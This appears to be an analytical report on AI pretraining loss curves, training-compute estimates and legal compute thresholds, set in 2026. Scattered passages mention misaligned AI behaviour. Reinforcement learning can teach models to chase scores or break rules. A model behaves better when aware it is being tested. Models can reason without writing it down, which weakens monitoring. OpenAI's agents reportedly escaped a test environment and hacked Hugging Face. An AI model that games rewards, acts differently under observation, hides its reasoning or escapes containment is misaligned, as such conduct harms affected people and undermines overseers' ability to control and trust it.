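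The timing is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of loss, because the mathematicians were using finished models whose post-training had also improved. Pachocki also matched abilities to loss levels after seeing the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss levels. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 was made in advance, but it includes no specific ability, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

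### The faster fall in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It plotted log-perplexity against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models. METR's range is roughly 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of both companies' figures. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model that had reached 0.732 by November.

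The early line averages over an uneven period. Most of the fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Apart from GPT-4.5, at 0.876, OpenAI's curve was then nearly flat for almost three years, until GPT-5.2. The steep decline began with GPT-5.3.

If the recent pace continues, a released model would reach Pachocki's next level, 0.68–0.70, five or six months after GPT-6.2 Astra. At the earlier pace, it would take about three to four years.

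With a fixed training recipe, scaling laws predict that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. A sudden acceleration therefore suggests that OpenAI changed something, perhaps by increasing compute much faster, finding better training methods, or choosing training text more like the test. Its own models may have helped find those methods. 虎嗅网 reports that one researcher on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining traced a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that another said an algorithmic idea worked only after Codex suggested changes.

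Release dates could also distort the slope. If OpenAI had shortened the time between training a model and releasing it, the curve would have steepened even if training had improved at a steady pace. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would remove this distortion and show how much of the fall in loss came from more compute.

### Could the acceleration be a measurement artefact?

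Toby Ord, who wrote the essay on the scaling paradox, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. One reason is that OpenAI tests on code, and recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall much faster than their loss on other text. The chart would then overstate the general improvement. Raschka also lists the choice of how much code to train on among the possible sources of pretraining gains. Newer models were also trained on more recent public code, so they may recognise tools and habits that were not in older models' training data.

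Zvi Mowshowitz doubts in Don't Worry About the Vase that the shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be, given the small amount of test data. Ivanov's LessWrong post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a more detailed reply, covering 19 reasoning models with public weights. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using three datasets for each group, all from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The losses on the three groups correlated strongly, so a model that predicted code well usually predicted the rest well too.

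This makes Ord's concern less serious but doesn't remove it. The losses on individual datasets sometimes correlated less strongly than the group averages, and OpenAI's test is a single dataset. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 kinds of English text and code so researchers would not have to assume that a loss on one kind extends to the others. None of the models Ivanov studied are OpenAI's. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the losses of the same 13 models on ordinary prose.

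The chart may also not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, a concern that Mowshowitz notes. The vocabulary grew from about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4 to about 200,000 in GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text in fewer tokens, which are harder to predict on average. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.96 with the new tokenizer, and the fall to GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01.

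A correction of that size would raise the pace before February 2026 to nearly 0.04 a year, and the later pace would still be about four times as fast. So the change of tokenizer in 2024 may have made the early years look flatter than they were, but it can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

### Anthropic's curve

The reply from Anthropic came from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, who had led the 2020 scaling-law study while working with OpenAI. He published Anthropic's losses alongside scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the values:

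| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
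| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but its decline sped up much less than OpenAI's. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, which also had a loss of 0.250, it fell by about 0.020 a year. From then until the internal model of November, it fell at about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. The later rate may be an overestimate, because the November model is unreleased and the earlier ones are dated by release.

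The two curves together are better evidence of an acceleration than OpenAI's alone. An oddity in OpenAI's test set can't have affected Anthropic's results, although both curves could exaggerate the trend in the same way if both companies trained on more code and tested on a lot of it. Both curves show a change in the same direction, but they don't provide a common figure for its size. Kaplan attributes the change to rapid progress in algorithms, and another Anthropic co-founder said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train.

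*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the shapes of the curves can be compared but their heights can't. Claude 1, from 2023, has a loss of 0.313 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but this difference is not evidence that Anthropic was years ahead from the start. For the same reason, the conversion to perplexity that works for OpenAI's figures should not be applied to Anthropic's.

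Percentage declines don't make the two companies' losses comparable, because each text has its own irreducible loss, or floor. From Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal model, loss fell by 28%. From GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's latest internal model, it fell by 26%. OpenAI's decline would be 53% of the loss above the floor if the floor for its code were 0.5, but only 29% if it were 0.1. Neither company's figures show where its floor is.

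Because the models' weights are public, Ivanov could compare models from different developers fairly by testing them on the same recent texts and correcting for tokenizers. For closed models, the companies would have to run the test themselves or let an independent evaluator do it, and they would have to keep the texts out of every company's training data.

### How well loss tracks ability

Kaplan's main evidence against relying on loss is a set of models that have nearly the same loss but very different scores. The three Claude Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279, yet their scores rose by more than 10 points in eight months. OpenAI's models differ even more on Anthropic's index:

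| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, to which OpenAI applied much more reinforcement learning than to GPT-4o, and pretraining loss leaves that out. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

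Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so these index scores don't fairly rank the two companies against each other. But Anthropic tested GPT-4.5 and o3 under the same rules, so those two scores can be compared. Anthropic's scores also aren't interchangeable with Epoch AI's, which put Fable 5.2 at 174 rather than 179.4.

Large differences in loss are more informative than small ones. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much lower loss than o3 and scores 27 points higher. Among the Claude models from Fable 5 onward, a lower loss always goes with a higher score, except that the internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores lower. It has about the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scores 3.6 points lower. Raschka finds it fascinating that loss still correlates so well with perceived real-world performance.

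Progress on OpenAI's loss and on Epoch AI's index also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but according to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the index. The same drop in loss therefore did not correspond to the same gain in index points in both periods.

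Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably explain much of the 2024 change. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures of ability, based on WeirdML V2, did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. Models taking WeirdML V2 have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these.

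Ivanov estimated how much models improve when loss stays the same, using 19 models that came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best scores among reasoning models with public weights rose by 13.3 points a year, so improvements that don't show up in pretraining loss accounted for about 52% of the pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

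The share could be quite different for the leading companies. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, loss didn't change, but scores on Anthropic's index rose at a rate of nearly 16 points a year, more than twice Ivanov's figure. That period included the change to reasoning models, while all of Ivanov's models could already reason.

Loss measures one important input to what a finished model can do, and over a large enough range it predicts capability well. But the claim that it measures intelligence goes too far, because loss can't be used to rank two models with different post-training. A company that knew only the losses would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3.

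The claim that pretraining has stalled is more understandable, because for almost three years it was roughly true of the base models OpenAI released. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. But a better base model was possible even then, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the models released around the same time. If GPT-4o had far fewer parameters than GPT-4, as Epoch AI believes, then matching GPT-4's loss was itself an advance in pretraining, and one that made the model cheaper to run. The curve includes only the models OpenAI chose to sell, and the falls in loss in 2026 showed that the company could train much better ones.

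People who expect rapid progress should be equally careful with the steep part of the curve. It covers less than a year and may reflect a one-off improvement in methods or data. The two sets of figures don't show that a fall of 0.156 a year will continue.

### The dispute over a limit on loss

Loss has several advantages as a basis for Pachocki's "common limits". It summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number and reaches a ceiling more slowly than benchmark scores. A fall in loss may indicate new abilities before anyone has a test for them. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, a stage that may itself be dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of METR's analysis, called perplexity a natural metric for such limits.

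Kaplan agrees that AI should not improve itself without human oversight, and he calls loss "an excellent research tool". But he argues that a limit on loss would stop the wrong models. For example, a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Ivanov estimates that capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result for public models also holds for closed ones. He points out that this slowdown might still be worthwhile. It could also be larger if gains from post-training depend on better base models.

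Kaplan also expects that developers would learn to make their losses look worse, because they would benefit from a bad score under this kind of limit. They could change how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, add other goals to the training objective, or leave a mismatch between the format of the training text and that of the test. The model could still be just as good after reinforcement learning. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, but it could be extremely capable in every other way.

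None of this would cost the company much, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Lowering a score on a capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. An auditor would also be more likely to catch that lie.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he considers more dangerous. A badly designed reinforcement learning task can teach a model to chase scores or break rules. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has linked some recent incidents to faulty tasks.

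Kaplan offers what he calls preliminary evidence that stronger base models are easier to align. Anthropic put four models through the same round of post-training and then ran automated audits for misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better. From the smallest base model to the largest, the scores were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which is the subject of his objection.

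OpenAI worries instead that lower loss makes models' reasoning harder to check, because its researchers found that as loss falls, models can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges the problem and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but he argues that better pretraining also produces better monitoring models. It is still unknown whether the monitors would keep pace, and the two companies' loss curves don't show this.

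The objection about reinforcement learning gains has the strongest support, because both companies' data show large gains at constant loss. The argument about gaming is plausible, but it describes what developers might do under a rule that doesn't yet exist. The claim that capping pretraining would make AI less safe has the weakest evidence.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of finished models. These would include a general capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed ways to track AI's share of research work and the oversight of AI agents. One weakness of a capability index is that a company can only measure it once the model exists, and by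 then the model may already be in use internally.

Two further measures are meant to deal with that. Both companies have committed to admitting independent evaluators, with access similar to employees', who could test models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that the company wait some days after a new model finishes training before using it for AI research. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, a limit that doesn't depend on any measure of ability.

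## Estimates of how much compute went into released models

Most AI companies keep the training compute of their best models secret, so nearly all the figures are outsiders' estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed enough to check a few of these estimates, and one forecaster then cut a detailed estimate by about three quarters.

### How outsiders make the estimates

The most reliable way to estimate training compute is the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per training token. DeepSeek published both counts for DeepSeek-V3, and the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Most closed models can't be estimated this way because their developers publish neither count.

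Outsiders can also start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is commonly 30% to 50% for large models, because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other.

DeepSeek's figures make it possible to check the operation count against the hardware. Pretraining took about 2.66 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. The utilisation this implies depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, because the H800 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones:

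| Precision | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Implied utilisation | Estimate if utilisation were 40% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 17% | 7.6 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit precision. An outsider who knew this might have multiplied the 8-bit peak speed by 40% utilisation, which is typical of 16-bit training, and estimated more than twice the true training compute. Using the 16-bit peak happens to give a closer estimate, although it is the wrong speed for most of the work. An operation counts as one FLOP at either precision, so the same FLOP total can take quite different amounts of chip time.

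Outsiders who don't know how many chips were used sometimes estimate compute from the cost of training. In early 2025 Anthropic told the writer of an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2025). If the cost was $30 million, at $4 per H100-hour, with 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, the training compute would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Inputs of $50 million, $2 per hour, 8-bit arithmetic and 45% utilisation are also reasonable, and would give 8 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much.

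The least direct method is to infer a model's size from its price and speed. A forecaster takes the price per token, subtracts a guessed profit margin and works out how many active parameters a chip could run for the remaining money. The forecaster then assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters and applies the 6 FLOP rule. Because the assumed number of tokens rises in proportion to the number of parameters, the compute estimate grows with the square of the estimated size. If the model is half as large as the forecaster thinks, the compute estimate is four times too high.

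Epoch AI keeps a public database of compute estimates and grades its confidence in each. It aims for a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 30 of a "speculative" one. A "likely" estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP therefore covers a range from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27. That is precise enough to plot a trend over ten years in which compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, but not to determine whether a particular model crossed a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

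### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked on the 2020 scaling-law study, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), he said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some took far less. A LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), cites a clarification that the figure includes post-training.

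McCandlish gave no figure for any single model, and "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong writer who has published many estimates of training compute, replied in the thread that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than that.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the statement yet, and the company benefits from looking efficient. But McCandlish used the statement to argue that regulations should cover more of Anthropic's models, which a company would be unlikely to do just for publicity. McCandlish also acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

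Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and revised the guess after the disclosure:

| Opus 4 models | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Precision | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | About 7 × 10^25 |

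Nesov's estimate of the model's size relied partly on what Anthropic earns from running it. The earlier guess assumed that chips serving Claude achieved 60% to 70% utilisation. The revised estimate assumes about 40%, which makes each parameter cost more to run, so the same price implies a smaller model. The revised compute figure comes from applying the 6 FLOP rule to the smaller size and the lower token ratio, each of which cuts the estimate by about half.

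Each version is also consistent with its own hardware figures. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic would take 88 days to reach the earlier figure, and 25,000 doing 16-bit arithmetic would take 85 days to reach the revised one. Internal consistency is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right. Nesov chose the new inputs to fit the disclosure, and other combinations would fit it too.

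Some outside estimates were about right. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that most leading models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than about three times GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 had 275 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, as leaks suggest, it probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then have taken less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits what Anthropic said about it in 2025.

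### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

Version numbers are a poor guide to training compute. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Until late 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra compute for post-training much more worthwhile. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind of post-training could match the performance of a model with $200 million of pretraining.

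OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, because it was under pressure from competitors and post-training a larger model requires slower and more expensive experiments. This is an inference from outside the company, but it suggests that GPT-5's release was a poor test of whether extra compute still helps, because OpenAI had probably reduced the compute.

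The absolute figures for GPT-4.5 are much less certain. Epoch AI uses $200 million as an illustrative pretraining cost but says in a note that the true cost was probably a little below $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour, 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, those amounts would pay for about 1.4 × 10^26 and a little under 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The growth figure in Mertens and colleagues' study of developers' efficiency implied about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, at least eleven times as much. That much compute would have cost over $5 billion at the same rates.

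In October 2026, the *New York Times* gave an estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not published a figure. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the training run was its largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. That fits what Epoch AI expected a year earlier, that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

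It also makes the newspaper's figure plausible. If the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would perform 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. The same number of H100s would take 292 days. But a shorter run on the same chips could have used a third as much compute, so this calculation doesn't confirm the figure.

If the estimate is right, GPT-6 Astra took about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4 did three and a half years earlier, a roughly threefold increase per year. The 50-fold increase spans two version numbers but is smaller than the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

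### A training run is only part of a company's compute

Commentators often mix up four quantities: the compute used in a model's final training run, all the compute a company uses for research, the capacity of its largest chip cluster, and the number of AI chips the whole industry buys. These differ greatly in size and don't always rise and fall together.

DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million is the best-known example. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.79 million GPU-hours, which include a little post-training, by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The figure excludes staff, chip purchases and, as DeepSeek stated, its earlier research and experiments.

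This sum is believable as the cost of one run, because the number of GPU-hours fits the size of the model and the amount of training text. Some readers compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on compute and concluded that DeepSeek was hundreds of times more efficient, while others concluded that it must be lying. A fairer comparison is with the few tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic gave as the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek's run cost perhaps a fifth to a ninth as much, though the two models were not equally capable.

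Anthropic's accounts show how small a final training run can be compared with the rest of a company's compute spending. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, according to Epoch AI, which took the figures from press reports of Anthropic's projections. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

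At $2 per H100-hour, 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A Claude model trained with less than that would account for less than 2% of the half-year's research compute bill. Anthropic trained several models in that time, including some it may never release, but the bill also covers experiments, failed runs, making training data and running AI agents that do research.

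Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how they divide up their compute, and gave its own figures as an example. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the week of 13–20 July, and research done by AI systems took about 12%. The two categories may overlap, and one week may not be typical. The total also can't be calculated from these percentages. They could still be useful if Anthropic published them regularly, because a rising share for research done by AI systems might be an early sign of faster progress that wouldn't show up in an estimate of a single training run.

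A developer's research spending can rise while its final training run shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. Anthropic's total compute spending has grown even faster. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At the rates above, a developer who spent $10 billion on a single run would get about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, 70 times the 10^26 FLOP that most of the year's Claude models stayed below. Inferring a run's size from a company's budget can therefore cause a far larger error than misjudging utilisation.

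The size of a company's cluster limits how large a training run can be, but it doesn't show how much compute went into a particular model, because the developer may use its chips for several runs at once or for customers. Counting the chips a developer owns can also mislead, because some developers rent most of their chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out.

Industry chip sales are less direct evidence of how much compute went into any particular model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. It says the rest probably went to smaller language-model companies, providers that run open models, and work on images, biology and robotics, among other uses. Epoch AI also estimates in its *Data Insights* series that Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s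 in the third quarter of 2026. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that many H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 35 hours.

The quantities also grow at different rates, according to several of Epoch AI's estimates:

| Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs (as of 2025) | 5 times a year |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times a year |
| Capacity of the largest single data center | 3.3 times a year (doubling every 7 months) |
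| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times a year |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times a year |

Training compute for the best models has grown more slowly than even the fivefold annual rate for the largest runs. Over the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by about 56, but Epoch AI found that most leading models used less than about three times as much as GPT-4. Some of the largest runs produced models that were not especially good, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. A forecaster who assumes that compute for the best models grows as fast as compute for the largest runs will overestimate how much those models used. The forecaster will also underestimate how effective compute is, because the models improved a great deal without the extra compute the forecaster assumed.

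The largest runs can't keep growing faster than the largest data centers unless developers train for longer, connect several sites or get more arithmetic out of each chip. Chip sales set a looser limit, because the leading companies use less than half of the world's AI compute and can increase their own compute faster than the industry total for some time by taking a larger share.

The boundaries of a single training run are becoming unclear. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining existing base models and release improved versions along the way. If so, two released models may share most of their training compute, and adding their totals would count the shared compute twice. Developers also use large models to write training text for smaller ones, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Including it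 would greatly raise the totals for some small models.

### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category or change the threshold.

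California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares laws in three states, reports that New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the size of the models covered as one of the main differences between laws, with American bills often setting a high compute threshold.

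With the figures above, the models fall on different sides of the two lines:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published figures | No | No |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | Leaks | Probably | Probably not |
| Opus 4 models | About 7 × 10^25 | Nesov's revised guess | Probably | Probably not |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement | Not disclosed | No |
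| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10^27 | *New York Times* | Almost certainly | Very probably |

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He said this would be reasonable, and argued that the laws should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

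McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for a gap that became obvious in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But SB 53 also defines the incidents that developers must report by the harm or danger involved, so lowering the compute threshold might not have been enough to cover this one.

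SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but a larger revision may come sooner. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and gain the power to shut down dangerous systems in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The 10^26 threshold remains in force until the legislature changes it.

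### Is compute a good first filter?

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds like these were shortsighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods already allowed small models to outperform much larger ones, and developers could improve a model after training in ways not reflected in its training compute. A fixed threshold would therefore miss dangerous models. Hooker suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

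In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for regulators to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk and should not determine which safety measures a developer has to take. Compute works as a first filter because developers can calculate it before training begins and can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. A threshold also spares small companies that could never afford a training run large enough to cross it.

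The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hooker objects to using a fixed compute threshold to determine which models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler defend an adjustable threshold for choosing which models to examine. They still disagree about how often the threshold will miss a model that matters, and how quickly regulators can correct it.

The Anthropic disclosure supports Hooker on the first point. Some models that advanced the frontier were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, about a year after SB 53 became law. This is the most serious kind of failure for a first filter, because later tests can clear harmless models that it flags but are never run on dangerous models that it misses. Gains in training efficiency will make any fixed threshold miss more models over time.

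Compute may still be useful as a filter despite this. Anthropic, which knows its own figures, responded by recommending a lower threshold, and Heim and Koessler's argument doesn't depend on the specific figure of 10^26. Outsiders' errors are also a weak objection to using compute in law, since a regulator can require the developer to report the number. Verifying that number is harder. If careful outsiders can be wrong by a factor of four, they have little chance of catching a developer who reports half the true figure, so a regulator would need access to the company's records or chips.

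Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP could also bring many more companies under the rules, because at the prices used above that much compute costs about $14 million, compared with $140 million for 10^26 FLOP. In California, SB 53's revenue condition would exempt most of them from the heaviest duties, but it would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which is more likely if Hooker's argument is right.

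The consequences may be greater for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a four-month run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 25,000 H100s, and one of 10^25 needs about 2,500, which would be much easier to hide. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for such agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish advances in training methods on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause in AI development therefore could not last as long.

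Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods found since then are about three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. Both numbers are guesses, and Nesov had just had to revise similar ones.

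## Measurements of algorithmic progress

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In the five years between them, researchers found better network designs and training settings, and developers learned to select and produce better training text. People usually call these improvements algorithmic progress, although much of the gain may come from data.

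Algorithmic progress makes raw FLOP a poor basis for comparing models from different years. By that measure, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 are equal. Algorithmic progress also makes fixed legal thresholds for training compute go out of date.

### Effective compute

Effective compute corrects for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

The efficiency gain is how many times as much compute a developer would need to reach the same performance with the base year's methods. Suppose a developer trained one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and another with 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and that 2026 methods need a third as much compute as 2024 methods for the same performance. The newer model used 4 times as much compute but has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute, because the developer would have needed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train an equally good model with 2024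 methods.

Under the published Chinchilla equation, training with 12 times the compute lowers the reducible loss by about a third, so it doesn't make the model 12 times as good.

### Estimating efficiency from past models

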